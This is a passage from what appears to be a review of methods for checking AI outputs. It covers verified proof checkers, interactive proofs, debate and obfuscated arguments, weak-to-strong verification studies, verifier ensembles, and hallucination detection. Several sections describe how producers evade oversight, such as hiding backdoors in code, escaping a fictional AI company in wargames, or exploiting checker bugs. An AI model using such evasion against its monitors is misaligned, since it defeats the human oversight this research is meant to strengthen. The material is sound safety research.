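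Lean now ships with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, because that version is unlikely to be affected by the same bugs.

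Breitner, who supervised the work, had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). If agents do start trying, defenders have the advantage that the same few checkers serve every proof, so each repair protects all later ones.

### Questioning the producer

Many true claims have no known short proof. A checker can sometimes still verify them by asking questions that the producer can't predict. Complexity theorists call this an interactive proof.

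Suppose a producer claims that two networks of 1,000 points have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The claim covers every possible relabelling, and there are far too many to try. Instead, the checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the producer which network it was. If the networks differ in structure, a powerful enough producer can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the producer can only guess. When the checker repeats the test 20 times with a new toss and shuffle each time, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million.

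The checker succeeds because it knows the right answer to its own question and the producer doesn't know the result of the coin toss. In the previous section's semiprime example, secret random choices helped the producer instead. The method needs questions of this kind, and nobody knows how to make them up for checking whether a plan is safe.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work that applies interactive proofs with a single prover to machine learning. Some of this work is meant to prove that a model's outputs are correct, and some to make them easier to follow. In one version, called a prover-verifier game, developers train a strong model to give answers that a weaker model can check.

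### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second strong model. The two models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who won. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Their example is a dispute about how many primes there are in some range. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six.

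1. Alice has to split the total, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure.
2. Alice splits the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure again.
3. Alice claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob challenges the latter.
4. Alice has to say which number it is, and chooses 15. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

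The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over all numbers of up to 100 bits would take about 100 rounds. If Alice had given the true count and split it honestly, Bob would have found nothing to challenge.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP. A judge working alone can answer only problems in P. If Alice may supply a witness, the judge can answer problems in NP. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further turn adds another such condition. Alice's claim about a question q is true if

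∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge rules in Alice's favour. "White can force a win" in a game of Go with a limited number of turns has the same form, and a novice can still count the final score.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a fixed polynomial-time test. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates between real models with human judges. Their hopes for such debates rest on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

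The researchers tested a simple version on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network, and could not misreport them. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating every possible false digit. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the dishonest side didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest side won on only 74.4% of the images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

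The debaters in this experiment saw more than the judge but did not have to reason better, and neither debater could fake the evidence. Later experiments mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in the experiments from 2023 and 2024 that debate makes judgements on standard datasets more accurate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

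In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and found several ways for a dishonest debater to win. They had remedies for most. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant, so they proposed letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can locate the error.

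Their simplest illustration uses a semiprime that is too large to factor, though both debaters can tell it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims it is prime and splits this into two claims: it has no factor below some number X, and it has none above X. At least one must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could find the false half at every step only because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power.

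A judge can't reject every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because that would also reject sound arguments. Whether the argument is sound or has a hidden flaw, one side says that every step is fine and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking a random sample of steps doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to distrust arguments like the factoring example, so they don't expect it to defeat a debate. They were more worried by physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked much like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 parts each when less than half expanded, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part to favour the honest side.

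This greatly weakens the case based on PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has only polynomial computing power, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. MA is a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error. Debate can still help a person judge an argument too long to read, but the argument must be either short enough for the debaters to find its flaws or robust enough that a few flaws don't change its conclusion.

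### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the producer write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. In doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol, an honest debater who does this can win without unlimited computing power. For a change to a large program, the producer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the full argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own computation is short.

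Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which keeps the debate short by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks the subclaim down further. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she names the right direction. A person judges only the last subclaim. In earlier rounds, the protocol measures Bob's error by comparing his estimate with his own estimates for the subclaims one level down.

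Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. Doing the same one level down reduces the error to about 0.01, so Alice can't benefit from a flaw without being able to find it. The proof also lets Bob consult Alice's strategy when making estimates, so Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

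However, Bob can also defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The protocol protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies must be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A claim that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has ρ = q, because an error in any one of them makes it false.

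Prover-estimator debate takes less computation than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so splitting a claim into many parts may be impractical. The protocol also rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, as a conservative checker would. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, and three of the authors later found and repaired the resulting error in the theorem.

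### Which claims have a short witness

Existence claims are the easiest to support, but a formal proof, if the producer can find one, can also serve as a usable witness for a precise universal claim. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines but counts as short because a program could check it in minutes.

A claim without a formal proof is a good candidate for debate if the debaters can work out which step is false, or if the conclusion would survive a few errors. The judge also needs evidence that neither side can invent. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which is pointless to debate if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, two models can't settle whether someone may read a medical record unless the judge can see the access rules.

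Experts often can't back what they know with short evidence that is easy to check. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident in many more cases than they could defend to a layperson step by step. An engineer may recognise a bad design from years of experience without being able to explain why, and a model may have learned similar intuitions from its training data.

Since a saboteur won't point out a backdoor, the checker has to require the producer to supply evidence that the program is safe, and reject the program if the producer doesn't. This is a reasonable requirement for a short program with a precise specification, but nobody has yet worked out what would count as evidence that a persuasive essay is harmless.

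## How far a weaker model can check a stronger one

When the producer supplies no evidence, the checker has to rely on its own ability to tell good outputs from bad. When researchers measured that ability on tasks with known answers, some models recognised right answers far better than they produced them, but checkers generally caught fewer errors as the producer got stronger.

### Learning to check without learning to produce

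The model that recognised Hamiltonian cycles but could not write one was a test of a theorem that Razin and colleagues had proved in 2025. The theorem concerns reward models, which score responses so that developers can train or filter other models. One type, the implicit reward model, is itself a language model. Its score for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

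where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gave the response before training, π(y|x) is the probability it gives now, and β is a positive constant. Because the same model can also write responses, some researchers suspected that it had to learn to produce right answers in order to recognise them, and that this made it a worse checker.

The theorem shows that a model can learn to rank correct responses above incorrect ones and still rarely write a correct one. Suppose every correct response must score at least δ above every incorrect one. A model can meet this standard even if training multiplied its chance of writing a correct response by no more than e^(δ/β). The score depends on how much training changed a response's probability, so the probability itself can stay tiny. If the original model wrote a correct route once in a trillion tries and δ equals β, the trained model still needs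 about 370 billion tries on average to write one, even though it ranks every correct route above every incorrect one.

In the experiment, every network had at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and the model learned from pairs of routes, one valid and one not. It failed to write a valid route for any network, even those it had trained on. A standard reward model, which has a separate output for the score, ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly, and the implicit model ranked 99.3% correctly.

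The theorem proves that such a checker can exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one for a given task. Hamiltonian cycles are also a favourable case, because the route contains everything needed to check it. The implicit models relied heavily on exact wording, and they usually ranked responses less accurately than standard reward models did when the text was paraphrased or translated. A checker can therefore do well on one producer's answers but worse on another's, even when the answers mean the same thing.

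### Difficulty, producer strength and checker strength

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran a much broader test, in which each of 15 models checked answers from all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language. The checker saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and it wrote out its reasoning before judging the solution correct or incorrect. The checker's job here is to catch wrong answers, so a right answer that it rejects is a false positive.

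Checkers accepted right answers more reliably on easier problems, meaning those that the 15 models solved more often. Their recall, the share of wrong answers they caught, showed no clear trend with difficulty, though two checkers that reasoned at length before ruling did have better recall on easier problems. Checkers probably reject more right answers on hard problems because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a checker that gets the problem wrong will reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

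Stronger producers mainly lowered recall, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected. Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared producers only on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so harder problems do not explain the drop. Weak producers often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic errors or never gave a final answer. Strong producers were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The pattern also held for the two checkers that reasoned at length and for one with 235 billion parameters.

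A drop in recall from 68% to 17% removes most of the benefit of checking. Suppose a producer is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker catches 68% of the wrong answers, about 82% of the answers it accepts are right. If it catches only 17%, about 63% are right, compared with 60% without a check.

A stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve the problems. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 on hard mathematics problems and hardly improved on hard questions of the other two kinds. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their accuracy as checkers differed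 by about 0.1, so a model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

This explains why a strong checker sometimes helps little more than a weak one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters on a producer's answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems and with the strongest producers, but in those cases neither filter raised the share of right answers by more than about ten percentage points.

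A developer can also choose a producer whose errors are easier to catch. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Combining many weak checkers

One weak checker may catch errors that another misses. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to choose the best of many answers to a question.

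The simplest way to combine checkers is to average their scores, but this gives bad checkers as much weight as good ones. On some tasks, the best checker picked a right answer 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst. Using the true answers to set the weights raised success by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. Weights learned from labels for only 1% of the data were much worse.

Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy from how often the checkers agree. It first turns every score into a yes-or-no vote and discards the least useful checkers. Suppose three remain, A, B and C, each better than chance and equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If their errors are independent, two checkers with accuracies a and b agree with probability

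ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Without labeling any answers, we can work out that the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, so A's vote should count most. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, in which a checker may be more accurate on right answers than on wrong ones. To do this, it needs a rough estimate of the share of all answers that are right, which it gets from labels for 1% of the test set, or about five to ten questions.

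When Llama 3.3 70B produced the answers, the ones Weaver chose were right 87.7% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 86.7%. Weaver improved on a majority vote among the answers by 13.5% and on a plain average of the checkers' scores by 17.1%.

The 400-million-parameter model imitates this ensemble by reading a question and an answer together and predicting Weaver's combined score. It keeps nearly all of the gain, but this doesn't show that a tiny model can judge a stronger one unaided, because its training scores came from an ensemble that included models as large as the producer. A model that imitates an ensemble also learns its mistakes. The producers' task was also to answer correctly, not to get a bad answer past the checker.

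### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Weaver's method assumes that the checkers err independently, and its accuracy estimates can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose A is still 90% accurate, but B and C are now copies of one model that is 60% accurate. They always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 58% of answers. The same equations now put the copies' accuracy at 100% and A's at 58%. Among 33 checkers, one pair of copies would distort the estimates less, but different language models learn from much of the same text and may share many errors.

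Adding checkers also helps less when their errors overlap. Two checkers that each miss 20% of faults will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same faults.

A checker can also share errors with the producer. Zhou and colleagues found that on some hard multiple-choice questions, checkers did worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer because that answer differs from its own. When the producer is also wrong, the two choose the same wrong option about half the time, and the checker accepts it. If right and wrong answers count equally, the checker's accuracy is about 0.25. With more possible answers, the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

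Models also have similar preferences. *TIGER* (2026) had three AI models and two PhD researchers rate research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. A reward model trained on one AI model's ratings predicted another AI model's preferences 76–91% of the time, but predicted the PhD researchers' preferences only 46–67% of the time. A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time. This is evidence that the models share preferences, not that they share errors, since nobody knows which ideas were better. But if three AI models agree that an idea is good, that is much weaker evidence of what a human expert would think than three independent opinions would be.

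Models can also favour their own work, which is a serious problem when a second copy of the producer does the checking. This bias persists in newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They judged that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Self-preference among AI judges was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. A related finding, that models prefer AI-written abstracts to human ones, had reversed, so models seem to favour their own work more than AI writing in general. Using a checker from another developer should therefore reduce self-preference, though it won't remove errors that both models share.

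### Judging research proposals

Shared tastes and biases matter most where no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time.

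The models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at carrying out tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking is unreliable. There was no sign that models with greater general ability judged better.

Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on well below half of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on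 those 18 pairs.

A low score on TASTE may partly reflect a difference in taste, since the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, avoided this problem by planting flaws. They took experiments from published machine learning papers, added one methodological fault to a copy of each, and asked models to pick the sounder design, showing each pair in both orders. Opus 5 scored 77.9%, so it can often recognise a definite fault. But models tended to choose the flawed design when it looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A producer that writes polished proposals could benefit from this without intending to deceive anyone.

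Models are further ahead at research when experiments give them feedback. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate program ran the experiments and reported the results. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task. A producer can use this feedback to improve its work, but a checker that reads only the proposal doesn't get it.

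### When the producer works against the checker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the producer tries to beat the checker. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get past oversight and the other tries to stop it. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, which the researchers fitted to the results of all the pairings. A model has separate ratings as producer and checker in each game. If the checker's rating is E_G and the producer's is E_H, the checker wins with probability

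p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the checker a 50% chance. A deficit of 200 points gives it 24%, and a deficit of 400 gives it 9%.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once extra ability stops helping. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. The slope of the line can differ between the two roles, so the same gap in general ability can matter more in one game than in another.

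| Game | What the producer tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from five other players | Both sides improve, checkers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | Both sides improve, producers faster | 10.0% |
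| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Checkers improve, producers hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, while a random player would almost never win the other games, so the Debate result is less encouraging than it looks. All four figures are projections from fitted lines, not observed success rates. The models were playing roles on instruction, and a model trained to evade oversight might play quite differently.

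The estimates allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger model. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have an 80% chance of success give a 64% chance overall. In the most favourable cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, several steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. Intermediate steps don't help if the game favours the producer even when both sides have equal general ability. Success generally fell as the total gap grew, even with the best number of steps. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a fault that one checker misses might make the next checker less reliable.

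### A checker one or two generations behind

None of these studies measures how much recall a checker loses with each new generation of producer. The closest case is Qwen2.5-72B checking Qwen3-32B, a smaller but stronger model from the next generation of the same family. The checker caught 17% of the errors, which may be unusually low because checkers are more lenient with closely related models. Even so, the result shows that a test on a weaker producer can greatly overstate recall. A developer who had measured recall on Llama-3.1-8B's errors would expect the checker to miss 32 of every 100 errors, but it would miss 83 of every 100 from Qwen3-32B.

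An older model checking a newer one should raise few false alarms on ordinary questions that both can usually answer. The newer model will make fewer errors, but the checker will catch a smaller share of them. On problems that only the newer model can solve, false alarms should rise too, because the checker will compare right answers with its own wrong ones. A checker two generations behind should miss a larger share of errors and raise more false alarms, though how much worse it does will depend on the task.

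The gap in ability between the two models should matter much less when the output contains what the checker needs, as a Hamiltonian cycle does, or when the checker has a reference answer. Training a checker for one narrow question may make up for its lower general ability, as developers of small fact-checkers and safety classifiers hope. A monitor can also examine an agent's actions as well as its text. For open-ended judgements such as those in TASTE, replacing the old checker with the newest model may not help.

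Developers therefore need to measure a checker's recall again whenever they change the producer, using errors that the new producer makes. Those errors are harder to collect than the old ones because the old checker will miss many of them. One way to find them is to give the new producer problems with known answers. Where no such problems exist, a fall in the number of flagged outputs could mean that the new producer makes fewer errors or that the checker misses more of them.

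## Checking for hallucination

A fact-checker often has help that other checkers lack, such as a source document or a search engine, and how well a small model checks facts depends largely on such help. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The company's profit rose by 20% last year." A checker with the annual report can look for the figure, but has to calculate it if the report gives only each year's profit. A checker with a search engine has to find a reliable source first, and one with neither has only what it learned in training.

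Models hallucinate even when they are given the source text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. In October 2026 the rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% across the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models are not reliably better.

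### The Is-It-Valid bound

Two theorems from 2025 seem to conflict on whether detecting false statements is easier than avoiding them. The one suggesting that detection is easier appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) and concerns base models, which are trained only to imitate a large body of text.

Let V be a set of valid statements and E a set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The training text follows a probability distribution p that contains no errors. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. Kalai and colleagues turn this producer into a checker by accepting a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They then imagine a test, called Is-It-Valid, that draws half its statements from p and half at random from E. If err_iiv is the share of these statements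 that the checker misjudges, then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the checker accepts and the total the training distribution gives them.

For a question about someone's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V| = 2 and |E| = 364. If the model has learned nothing about the birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects everything. It is wrong only on the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, for producing answers, compared with 50% for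 checking them. The true rate for producing answers is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error. It also gives probability 1 to a response that may be rare in the training text, so δ can be close to 1, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero. So hallucination is inevitable only for models that are calibrated to their training text, as base models tend to be. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model's error rate to be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

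Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then awarding one point for each right answer and deducting nine for each wrong one. A guess then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 90%.

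The bound shows that the probabilities of a base model that rarely errs can be used to check outputs well, but not that a smaller model can do the checking. The errors in the Is-It-Valid test are also random, while a real checker is given the errors that the producer is most likely to generate.

### When the checker sees only true statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less favourable result for checking. In its model, a "language" is the set of all statements that are true in some possible world. The checker has a list of candidate languages but isn't told which is the real one, K. An adversary shows it the true statements one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show each one. The checker can also check whether a given statement belongs to G, the set of everything the producer might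 output. After every step it guesses whether G contains a false statement, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a checker can succeed at this exactly when it could identify K from the same examples. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every candidate language contains a finite set of telltale statements that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. This condition rarely holds. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), it fails even for the collection of all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

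In one simple case where detection fails, all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all are true or exactly one is false. The producer might output any of them.

1. The adversary shows the true statements in turn but holds back number 5. If 5 is false, the checker has to notice, so at some point it must declare an error.
2. The adversary then shows number 5, which was true all along, and holds back a later one.
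3. By repeating this forever, the adversary shows every statement and still causes endless false alarms.

A producer in the same position can avoid errors by always choosing a number higher than any it has seen. Once it has seen an example higher than the false statement, if there is one, everything it outputs is true. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a strategy that eventually stops making errors exists for every countable collection of infinite languages. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) contrasts their result with E. Mark Gold's "drastically negative" 1967 results on identification.

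Some collections allow detection. If the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the smallest number in the examples will eventually identify the real one. Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as one where detection is impossible, but that appears to be a mistake, since the number i is a telltale for the multiples of i.

Detecting hallucination becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary must also list false statements and mark them as false. The checker can then wait until the list includes a false statement that the producer might output. But the wait could be arbitrarily long, and the checker recognises only errors already on its list. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a checker needs.

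### Why the theorems do not conflict

The two theorems describe different tasks. Is-It-Valid provides labelled errors, involves judging one statement at a time, and allows some mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues' impossibility result is about a checker that never sees a labelled error, has to decide whether an entire, possibly infinite, set of outputs is free of falsehoods, and must eventually stop making mistakes.

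The producers also differ in how freely they can choose what to say. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's producer can stick to safe statements, while Kalai and colleagues' base model has to match its training text, including obscure birthdays. A chatbot is closer to the base model because its users choose the questions, and its only safe response to many of them is "I don't know".

The Is-It-Valid test is the better guide for monitoring single outputs, and Karbasi and colleagues' theorem for certifying that a model never hallucinates. Neither guarantees that a checker trained on labelled errors will learn to recognise falsehood. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that read a model's internal activations. On the RAGTruth dataset, the leading method ranked a hallucinated response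 above a sound one about 73–75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A rule that flagged every response in one type of task, turning structured data into text, scored 71%. One of the models that wrote the responses hallucinated in 86% of its answers to this task, compared with about half of its answers to the other two. Detectors trained on RAGTruth all did little better than guessing when tested on another dataset.

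### Checking against a supplied document

Small models do best at grounded checking, where they only have to judge whether a document supports a claim. The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. Like Zhou and colleagues' tests, it is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, so guessing scores 50%.

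*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a model with a billion parameters to write a short rationale before its verdict. The model trained on 24,100 examples from the benchmark's development set, with rationales written by GPT-4o-mini. It scored 78.1%, slightly above GPT-4o at 75.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2%. This score depended on training with rationales, as a version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. The comparison with the large models somewhat favors the small model because it, unlike them, had trained on claims from the same datasets.

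Scores have barely changed with newer and larger models. The table combines Rao and colleagues' results with the leaderboard scores that Hobbs and Hinson recorded in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed frontier model on about a tenth of the claims.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
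| Frontier model, on a sample | Not disclosed | 79.6% |

Checkers with similar overall scores can make different errors. Two fast commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. The frontier model was stricter. If one claim in ten is unsupported, a fast checker given 1,000 claims would catch 67 of the 100 unsupported ones, miss 33 and wrongly flag 99 supported ones. The unsupported share would fall from 10% of all claims to 4% of those the checker accepts. That is a useful reduction, but someone would have to review 166 flagged claims, most of which are supported.

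Confident approvals are more reliable. When both fast checkers were highly confident that the document supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but these approvals covered only a fifth of the claims. Hobbs and Hinson's system sent the rest to the frontier model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with one small checker. Hobbs and Hinson report that, on 495 claims, the small checker and the frontier model were statistically tied in accuracy but made different errors, and that combining them changed the cost more than the accuracy.

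### Does the checker use the document?

A model given a document to check a claim against may still answer from memory. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims about Wikipedia articles and cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. A model that relied on the document should switch to "not enough information". Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth, which means it often gave the same verdict without the sentences it had cited. GPT-4o-mini kept 45% and 22%. Some articles probably contained further evidence, which would partly explain the accuracy kept after the first deletion but explain less of what remained after the fourth.

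Ordinary fine-tuning made this worse. It raised the Llama model's accuracy from 83% to 96%, but the model kept 89% of that accuracy after the deletions. Deng and colleagues also trained it on documents with the evidence removed, for which the right answer was "not enough information". Its accuracy stayed at 96%, and it kept less than 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion. Answering from memory does little harm when the claim is a well-known fact, but it matters much more when the document is a private record or corrects something the model learned in training.

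Whether a document supports a claim is a different question from whether the claim is true, because the document may be wrong or incomplete. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) shows how often researchers confuse the two. Many tests of hallucination detectors supply a short reference answer and count anything beyond it as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris, on the Seine", a strict checker flags the true addition. The paper compares human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers with automated labels, including those from seven AI judges. The automated labels agreed with people much less than two people agreed with each other, and many leaned strongly towards false alarms. Asking the judges about factual correctness instead of support reduced this bias in most cases. Using more capable judges,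 including frontier models, did not by itself remove it.

### Errors in the benchmarks

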